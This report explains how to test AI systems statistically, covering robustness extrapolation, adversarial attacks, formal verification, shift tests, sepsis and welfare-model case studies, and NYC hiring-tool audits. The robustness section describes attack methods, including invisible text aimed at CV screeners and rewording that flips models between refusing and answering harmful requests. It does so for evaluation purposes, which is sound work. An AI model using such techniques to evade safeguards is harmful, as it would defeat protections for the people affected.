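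A small weak spot would make this extrapolation badly wrong. Suppose one disturbed image in 10,000 makes the system confidently overlook a pedestrian. A test with 1,000 copies would miss this 90% of the time. The sampled scores could then fit a normal curve perfectly, and the method could give a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate was 100,000 times higher. The Anderson–Darling test offers little protection because it assumes that the curve fits unless the samples show otherwise. A provider with few samples is therefore more likely to pass, as with a significance test for bias.

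The calculation also starts only from images that the system classifies correctly, so it leaves out errors that occur without any disturbance. The CV screener could have a disturbance rate of nearly zero and still decide wrongly on 19.6% of applicants. In addition, RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image, while the limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if one misread image could cause a failure, the limit per image would have to be about one in 100 trillion.

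The braking example describes what a developer would do and what would happen if the system passed, but it contains no measurements, so it does not show that any system can meet the limit. *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic fault, that the proofs do not hold if the scores are not normally distributed, and that industry has not adopted the tools. The certificate doesn't cover fairness, deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. If the scores are not normally distributed, the proposal allows the provider to narrow the range of disturbances until they are, and to declare the rest uncertified. An authority should be wary of this option, because the provider could use it to leave out the disturbances that cause the most trouble.

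The proposal is right to require a numerical limit before the test. But a provider can check a limit like 1% by ordinary counting, and the normal curve is too weak a basis for certifying a limit of one in a billion.

### What a failed attack proves

A system that fails on one in a million random alterations may fail every time against an attacker who searches for the alterations that cause failure. In a standard attack on an image classifier, the tester uses the network's internal calculations to find tiny changes that raise the score of a wrong answer, makes them, and repeats this many times, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. An attack on a CV screener might use text that the software reads but recruiters can't see.

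A successful attack proves that the system is vulnerable. If 1,000 attacks fail, the tester cannot conclude that fewer than 0.3% of future attacks will succeed, because the attempts are not a random sample of what attackers will do. A better attack method may work on the first try. Some defences also make successful attacks harder to find without removing the weakness. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine published defences with attacks designed for each one, and broke six completely and one partly.

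A standard attack can miss safety violations that verification software finds. For an annual competition between verification programs, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set 186 tasks on collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. Each task was to determine whether any input within a given range would violate a safety rule. Three programs solved every task, proving the rule in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47. A deliberately simple program that relied on a standard attack found only 38 of the 47 violations. A tester who used that attack alone would have mistaken the other nine cases for safe ones.

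On 200 image-classification tasks, the same simple attack found 33 violations, as many as the winning program. The winning program proved robustness in only 127 of the remaining 167 cases and left the other 40 unresolved. The competition also includes artificial networks built to hide violations from standard attacks.

Robustness results depend heavily on how much the test allows inputs to change. A common benchmark for small colour images permits each colour value to move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, which people barely notice. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues set a record with a classifier that recognised about 74% of the images under a standard set of attacks, compared with about 94% without them.

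A provider that reports an attack test should describe the changes it allowed, what the attackers knew about the system, how many attempts they made and whether they adapted their methods to its defences. Tests by attackers with full access to the model provide stronger evidence than tests by outsiders who see only its decisions. Even so, nobody can convert a result such as "no successful attack in 500 hours" into a failure rate, because it describes the attackers' effort.

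### Proving that no failure exists

Formal verification replaces the search with a proof that covers every input in a defined range. For an input *x*₀ and a permitted change ε, the software tries to prove that the classifier *f* satisfies

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀) for every *x* with max |*xᵢ* − *x*₀*ᵢ*| ≤ ε

Most leading programs calculate limits on what each part of the network can produce, and split the problem when the limits are too loose. Suppose a toy network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, and its output is max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). The company wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term can reach 1, so adding their limits gives 2, which is too high to prove this. The program then splits the range at zero. On each side, one term is always zero and the other is at most 1, so the output never exceeds 1 and the proof succeeds. A real network may need an enormous number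 of splits.

The competition's hardest image tasks came from networks that developers had specially trained to be easier to verify. Before choosing the tasks, the developers ran the leading program on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. The results for three of the six networks were:

| Images and permitted change per colour value | Correct without changes | Correct and proved robust | No answer in time |
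|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 steps | 85% | 60% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 steps | 58% | 35% | 1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 of 255 steps | 42% | 28% | 4% |

For the first network, the share of images that it classifies correctly despite any permitted change is therefore between 60% and about 75%. An attack test can give only an upper limit on that share. The lower limit comes from a proof, but at a large loss of accuracy. The network in the second row classifies only 58% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94% for the classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues tested only with attacks.

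Size is the other obstacle. The two best programs solved 20 of 21 tasks on a set of image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input values could vary. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some of this network's tasks change a single pixel and others change all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The competition's image transformers had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions.

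The text task in the 2026 competition avoids this problem by verifying only the last step. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The testers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw a box around the resulting numbers, and ask for a proof that every point in the box gets the same answer. The proof does not cover new rewordings that the language model places outside the box, and a CV screener of similar design would have the same gap.

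Verification looks more promising for systems with a modest number of numerical inputs, such as some credit scorers. In one competition task, networks with up to 262,000 parameters estimated the remaining life of aircraft parts. The properties to be verified included monotonicity, meaning that moving an input in one direction never moves the output the wrong way. Seven programs solved all 62 cases, proving the property in 45 and finding violations in 17. A lender could similarly try to prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score when everything else is equal.

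Proof software can contain errors. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the program in fourth place and one from the winner. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months mostly with an AI coding tool, had none. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many programs analyse a network as if it used exact numbers, but a deployed network calculates with rounded ones, which can change the result close to a decision boundary.

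### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but reaches larger systems. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version in 2019. Instead of classifying an image once, the system classifies many copies with random noise added and gives the most common answer. If the true share of noisy copies that produce this answer is at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, no change smaller than

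*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed system's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *R* is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, taken over all their colour values.

The system has to estimate *p* from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. The lower 95% limit for *p* is then 99.7%, and *R* is 0.69. If only 900 copies agree, *R* falls to 0.30. Even a distance of 0.69 is small when spread evenly over an image with 150,528 colour values, because each value changes by less than half of one of its 255 steps.

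Cohen and colleagues achieved a guaranteed accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, for changes smaller than 0.5. By 2022, Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71%, using a separate image model to remove the noise first. Their two models together had more than 800 million parameters, several times as many as the largest network in the verification competition.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed system, so a provider that sells the original classifier cannot use it. For each decision, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and the classifier must run hundreds or thousands of times. More noise extends the guarantee but makes images harder to recognise. Text needs a different kind of noise, such as random deletions, and the guarantee then concerns the number of changed words. A thoroughly reworded CV would usually fall outside it.

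### Rewording and language models

Providers of text systems can still measure how often harmless changes alter the result. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the versions classified 97.2% and 96.6% of the altered sentences correctly. With every possible single-letter typing error, the figures were 94.6% and 93.8%. The typing errors violated RoMA's normality assumption, so its statistical guarantee did not apply, but its estimates from 500 sentences were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures.

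Larger models can be sensitive too. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing the spacing and punctuation in a prompt could move the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, by up to 76 percentage points. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes in phrasing made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. These figures come from particular models and tasks, so a provider can't apply them to a CV screener built on a newer model.

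The company can measure its own rate by making ten versions of each of 1,000 CVs. It might reorder sections, swap synonyms and change the layout, then have people check that the meaning stays the same. As in the name tests, it needs repeat runs of the original CVs as a baseline. It should treat the versions of each CV as a cluster when it calculates the interval.

The average doesn't show how many applicants could get a different decision. If each version had a 5% chance of changing the decision, independently of the others, about 40% of the CVs would get a different decision in at least one of the ten versions. If the same few borderline CVs accounted for all the changes, the share could be as low as 5%. The company could then send those applications to a recruiter, but doing so for 40% of all applications would be impractical.

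### Whether some groups are less protected

Average robustness can hide large differences between categories. Levy and Katz estimated failure rates of 2.9% for images of cats and 0.6% for trucks with the same classifier and disturbance. They suggest a separate limit for each category, since a car that misreads a stop sign does more harm than one that misreads a parking sign.

Similar differences exist between groups of people. Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers, including ones trained on photos of faces, and found that almost all were less robust for some subgroups than for others, meaning that a smaller change to the image was enough to alter the classifier's answer. Some of these subgroups differed by race or sex. Comparing ordinary error rates might not have revealed these differences.

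The company can use the scan test to check whether scanning affects one group more than another, without collecting new data. Suppose 28 of the 84 decisions that turned from right to wrong concerned group B. That is 7% of its 400 applicants, compared with 3.5% of the 1,600 in group A (p ≈ 0.002). The cause could be names with accents that the scanning software garbles, or foreign certificates with an unfamiliar layout. Error rates on clean files would not reveal either problem. If group B also sends scans more often, the gap will be wider in actual use than in a test that damages every CV equally.

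## Tests at new sites and pilots under real conditions

All the company's test applications, damaged or not, came from its existing clients. A hospital that buys the screener will attract different applicants, and its recruiters may look for different things in a CV. Random sampling supports the 19.6% error rate only for the population the company sampled, which doesn't include the hospital's applicants.

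### How a new site can differ

The mix of applicants may change. Statisticians call this covariate shift if people with the same CV are still equally likely to be qualified. Suppose the screener errs on 15% of applicants with conventional careers and 38% of career changers. Career changers made up a fifth of the original sample, which gives the overall 19.6%. If they made up half of the hospital's applicants, the error rate would be 26.5%. The company can calculate this without judging a single new application, by weighting each old result by

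*w*(*x*) = P_new(*x*)/P_old(*x*)

The weight is 2.5 for career changers and 0.625 for everyone else. The method fails for types of applicant missing from the old sample.

The outcome may also become rarer or more common, while qualified and unqualified applicants each look the same as before. This is label shift. Precision can then fall sharply while the error rate barely moves, as in the earlier example where only 5% of applicants were qualified. The screener's scores would also need correcting:

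new odds = old odds × (new base odds/old base odds)

If 20% of the hospital's applicants were qualified instead of 46%, a score of 0.8 that was accurate for the old clients would mean only a 54% chance that an applicant is qualified.

Under concept shift, the same CV calls for a different decision than it did before. "Team leader" may describe someone with three colleagues in a shop or someone who runs a ward, and the hospital may require a licence that no earlier client needed. Weighting old results cannot correct for this, so someone has to judge a sample of the hospital's own applications.

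### Testing for a shift

Two-sample tests check whether two sets of data could have come from the same population. For a single number, such as years of experience, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max |*F*_old(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|

The result is significant at the 5% level if *D* exceeds about 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*)), where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples. With 2,000 old applications and 500 new ones, the threshold is 0.068. If 40% of the old applicants and 50% of the new ones had less than five years' experience, *D* would be at least 0.10, so the test would detect a shift.

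Whole CVs have too many characteristics to compare one at a time. The company can train a second model to distinguish old applications from new ones, then test it on applications it has not seen. If 250 of these are old and 250 are new, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, and accuracy above about 54% is statistically significant. The company can then examine which features the second model relied on. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared several approaches in 2019 and got the best results by applying two-sample tests to the outputs of an already trained classifier.

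A significant result shows that the applications differ, but the screener may work as well as before, or better. If only a tenth of the hospital's applicants were career changers, the screener's error rate there would fall to 17.3%, and a test could still detect a shift. As with gaps between groups, very large samples also make trivial differences significant. Tests that compare only CVs cannot detect the hospital's new licence requirement, because it changes which applicants are qualified but not the CVs.

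Tests for shift can therefore warn the company that the data have changed, but it still needs labelled cases from the new site to measure performance. If recruiters judged 200 random applications to the hospital and the screener got 52 of them wrong, its estimated error rate there would be 26%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 33%.

### A sepsis model outside its developer's data

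Medical researchers use the term "external validation" for testing a model on patients from outside the developer's own data. In a well-known case, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

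Wong also led the largest study of the second version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the developer's figures alongside those from both studies.

| Model | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in the external study | Precision of alerts in the external study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (2021 study) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 | 12% |
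| Version 2 (2026 study) | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |

The first gap arose partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said this definition is less meaningful to patients and hospitals, though Epic's analysis was not wrong.

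A model trained this way can learn to detect signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Epic's first version used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers limited it to data from before any tests or treatment. Testing on held-out patients from Epic's own data could not have revealed this, because their labels had the same flaw as the training labels.

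Epic replaced the model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new version uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis and that hospitals train it on their own records. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

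Wong and colleagues tested the new version of the sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
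| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUC roughly matched Epic's own figures. But the thresholds show that a provider can promise little about a site it has not tested. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even though it had trained the model on its own patients. The model did worse at the two specialist centres, where sepsis tended to develop later and patients were more complex. An earlier study of nine hospitals found a similar pattern for version 1, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

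These results probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. The hospitals were already using its alerts, and a doctor who sees an alert may order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues note this risk, although sepsis rates did not change after the switch. Following Epic's advice, they also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of Michigan's cases.

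Measured performance also depends on the unit of analysis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for version 2 of the model when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction counts. Nurses and doctors receive the predictions one at a time, so the lower figure may be closer to their experience.

The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools had lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than in the company's own.

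### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested its system more thoroughly than most organisations do. The model, Smart Check, was meant to take over from caseworkers the job of deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did.

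Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests in detail. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, worked with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave the journalists the code, ran their tests on its confidential data and returned the totals. The city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results exactly, so small differences in the figures mean little.

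Smart Check scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. It did not use nationality, sex or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse gives these results for the original model:

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
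| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants in the last row and against non-Dutch applicants in the other three. The city chose the false positive share, in the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That is a defensible aim, but the metric understates the risk to some people. By these figures, about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants needed investigation, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

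Before any live use, Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that, measured by false positive share, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

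To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training cases. Among past cases that had needed investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. They did the reverse among cases that had not needed it. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal, and in internal tests the model's accuracy was 20% higher than the caseworkers'. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

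The live pilot in spring and summer 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model led to more investigations, and the share that found a problem was barely higher than before. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive.

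The disagreement about performance is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no parallel group for comparison. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The p-value would be 0.16, so this relative difference of 22% could easily be due to chance. If both rates were twice as high, the same relative difference would give a p-value of 0.03.

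One fairly clear cause of the extra investigations is that more than half the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. If the model's scores were accurate for the training data and only the share of cases needing investigation differed, the formula for label shift would turn a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. A higher threshold could have corrected for this difference. Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. It could have come from chance, a change in who applied or an overcorrection.

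Alderman Rutger Groot Wassink stopped the project in late November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months of testing. In effect, the city required proof that the model did not discriminate, as an equivalence test would, and found its evidence insufficient.

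The best defence of the project is that the testing worked. Without the first trial, Amsterdam would have launched a model with a strong bias against migrants, and the pilot then showed that the correction for this bias did not last. The city spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and stopped before the model went into routine use. It then returned to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, called this "a bit like no decision".

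Critics reply that some of the testing should never have happened. The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It considered the model disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that correcting for nationality would not protect combinations of characteristics, such as migrant women. The city had also not checked the results for parents, and Lighthouse found that the correction had widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

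The defence seems right about the first trial but weaker about the pilot. The city could have run the corrected model on new applications without acting on the results, as it had done with the original. That would probably have revealed the high number of flags and the new pattern of errors without exposing anyone to a needless investigation.

### How a threshold changes measured bias

Police facial recognition compares a photo with a database and returns a match if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's national measurement institute, tested an NEC system for London's Metropolitan Police and found that results varied considerably with the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* summarises the results for live searches against a watchlist that included 178,000 filler images. At thresholds of 0.56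 and 0.58, significantly more Black people than white or Asian people were falsely matched. At 0.60 to 0.62, there were eight false matches and no significant difference between groups. At 0.64 and above, there were no false matches.

A higher threshold prevents false matches but leaves the tester with too few of them to compare groups. Suppose the eight false matches had come from three equally large groups with the same true rate. One group would have six or more of them about 6% of the time, so even six in one group would not be significant at the 5% level.

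An invented example shows what can happen to the underlying bias. Suppose that in searches for people who are not in the database, the best scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both groups, but group B's mean is half a standard deviation higher than group A's.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above A's average | False matches, A | False matches, B | Difference | Ratio | Expected false matches in 1,000 searches per group |
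|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 | 23 and 67 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.5 points | 4.6 | 1 and 6 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 0.02 points | 7.3 | Probably none |

Raising the threshold shrinks the difference, increases the ratio and makes both harder to detect. The difference matters more to the people concerned, because fewer of them are falsely suspected. But a provider should not describe the system in the last row as unbiased. At higher thresholds, the system also misses more true matches.

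In December 2025, the Home Office published test results for the system that police across the UK use to search the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) had tested the system's algorithm, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, in an operational setting. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, when the system ran at a lower threshold, searches for people who were not in the database produced false matches 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, and the rate was particularly high for Black women.

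Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. They ordered a higher threshold, and police forces then argued for overturning it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the problem only in late 2025 and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Measuring bias by group and threshold had given the police a workable remedy, but no outside body could insist on it.

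The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use the technology. It planned to test the new algorithm in early 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's earlier test says that some settings of the Idemia algorithm combine high accuracy with "no significant demographic variation in performance". A finding of no significant variation is reassuring only if the test could have detected a variation large enough to matter.

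Error rates from live use also depend on the denominator. Parliament's research office, POST, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were correct at a threshold of 0.6, so 0.5% of alerts were wrong. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, presumably as a share of all faces scanned.

### Testing the tool and its users together

British police stress that trained operators check every suggested match, and Amsterdam's investigators checked every flagged application. Such checks can remove errors, but people may trust the tool more for some groups than for others. Suppose recruiters turn down 10% of the applicants whom the screener selects from group A and 25% of those from group B. The interview rates would then be 45% and 25%, a ratio of 0.55, compared with 0.66 for the screener alone. The ratio could rise if recruiters instead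 interviewed many of the group B applicants whom the screener had rejected.

Experiments show that people can trust an AI tool blindly or unevenly across groups. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates without a biased tool, but favoured the same group as the tool up to 90% of the time when it was biased. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw a risk score raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. Testing the score alone would not have detected that effect.

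The company could randomly assign applications to recruiters who see the screener's recommendation and recruiters who do not, then compare the gap between groups in each arm:

effect of the tool on the gap = (A − B with the tool) − (A − B without it)

This takes more data than testing the screener alone. With the 2,000 applicants split evenly between the arms and interview rates around 40%, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. The company can reduce it by having two recruiters judge each application, one with the recommendation and one without. It should use many recruiters, because each one's decisions form a cluster. It should also give them realistic workloads, because a recruiter with 20 CVs and a researcher watching may check recommendations more carefully than one with 300 CVs and a deadline.

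The comparison also shows whether people with the tool do better than people without it, which Amsterdam's pilot did not establish. For the sepsis model, Wong and colleagues compared alerts with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. When the model caught a case, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours earlier, depending on the site. The study did not measure the model's effect on deaths, so it does not show whether patients benefited from the extra time.

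### What the AI Act allows before launch

Article 60 of the AI Act lets providers test the high-risk systems listed in Annex III under real conditions before they go on the market. The provider must send a test plan to the national market surveillance authority and register the test. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more if it explains why.

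Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. For example, an employer testing a CV screener must be able to bring back a rejected applicant before filling the job. In law enforcement, a provider may run the test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the provider must delete their data afterwards.

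These conditions would have changed Amsterdam's pilot considerably, because the Act lists systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. The city would have had to ask each applicant for consent, and people who depend on an authority for their income may not feel free to refuse.

Consent also makes the sample less representative. If career changers agreed to take part half as often as other applicants, they would make up 11% of the test instead of 20%, and the screener's measured error rate would be 17.6% instead of 19.6%. The company can correct for this by weighting, as with any covariate shift, if it knows the share of career changers among all applicants, but not for reasons to refuse that do not appear in a CV.

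## What audits and surveys show about testing in practice

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias voluntarily. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits for many automated hiring tools, and the audits they publish show how a statistical test works when it is compulsory. Regulators and manufacturers also publish summaries of the evidence behind medical AI devices, which provide a second set of records.

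### The audit that New York requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Auditors are not independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

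The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules, which took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the running example, group B's ratio is 0.66. The auditor must calculate 23 ratios, one for each of two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.66 and keep using the screener.

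In the city's worked example, women have a ratio of 0.98 and no racial group is below 0.84. When sex and race are combined, Native American women have a ratio of 0.79, the only one in the example under four-fifths. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. An auditor could omit this group because it makes up 0.7% of the data, and the rules let auditors leave out any category below 2%.

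For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median of the whole sample. The resulting impact ratio can differ greatly from the ratio at the cutoff an employer actually uses. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with the same average, but group B's standard deviation is 20% smaller. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If an employer interviews only people above a cutoff that 10% of group A reaches, about 5.5% of group B will reach it, and the ratio will be 0.55.

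### Why so few audits are public

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of these employers hire Cornell graduates. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other 253 did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a screening tool's score the same weight as a recruiter's rating would not need an audit, even if another employer using the same tool did. An employer for which no audit was found may also use no such tool, be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted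 its audit somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can confirm that an employer complies but not that it doesn't.

The low count also does not measure how the law affected the tools themselves. Some employers avoided automated tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. If those tools were biased, the law may have reduced discrimination without producing any audits. A vendor could also have corrected a tool before its first audit, so the audit would show a good ratio but not the improvement. To measure the effect, researchers would need selection rates by group from before and after July 2023, preferably including employers in other cities for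 comparison.

The tools in published audits probably have better impact ratios than the average tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues point out that a low ratio can help someone sue the employer, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the maximum fine for not publishing, which they put at $547,500 a year. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may just have stopped using the tool.

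Withholding audits can distort the published results. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 40 find a ratio below 0.8. If only 2 of those 40 publish their audits, while 30 of the other 60 do, about 6% of published audits will contain a ratio below 0.8, compared with 40% of all audits.

### What the published audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 31 organisations, published up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure counts audits, whereas the nine in 386 counts ratios, so the two need not conflict. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and were spread randomly over audits with 23 ratios each, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. A vendor could therefore report that 98% of ratios pass, while a critic could describe the same results as four in ten audits showing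 a problem.

Missing data are a more serious difficulty. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, more applicants lacked this information than had it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the ratios could move. If *a* people in a group applied, *s* of them were selected and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from

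*s*/(*a* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

If another 100 people had applied to the company in the example without stating their group, and all of them belonged to group B, that group's selection rate could be between 26% and 46%, and its impact ratio between 0.53 and 0.93. Under the same assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they divided the applicants with no stated group in the same proportions as those whose group was known, the share fell to 28%.

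Some audits did not test how the tool treated real people. The rules allow artificial test data if an employer has too few past applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used such data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such a test will find roughly equal rates for any large groups, however biased the tool is.

### Choosing the figures

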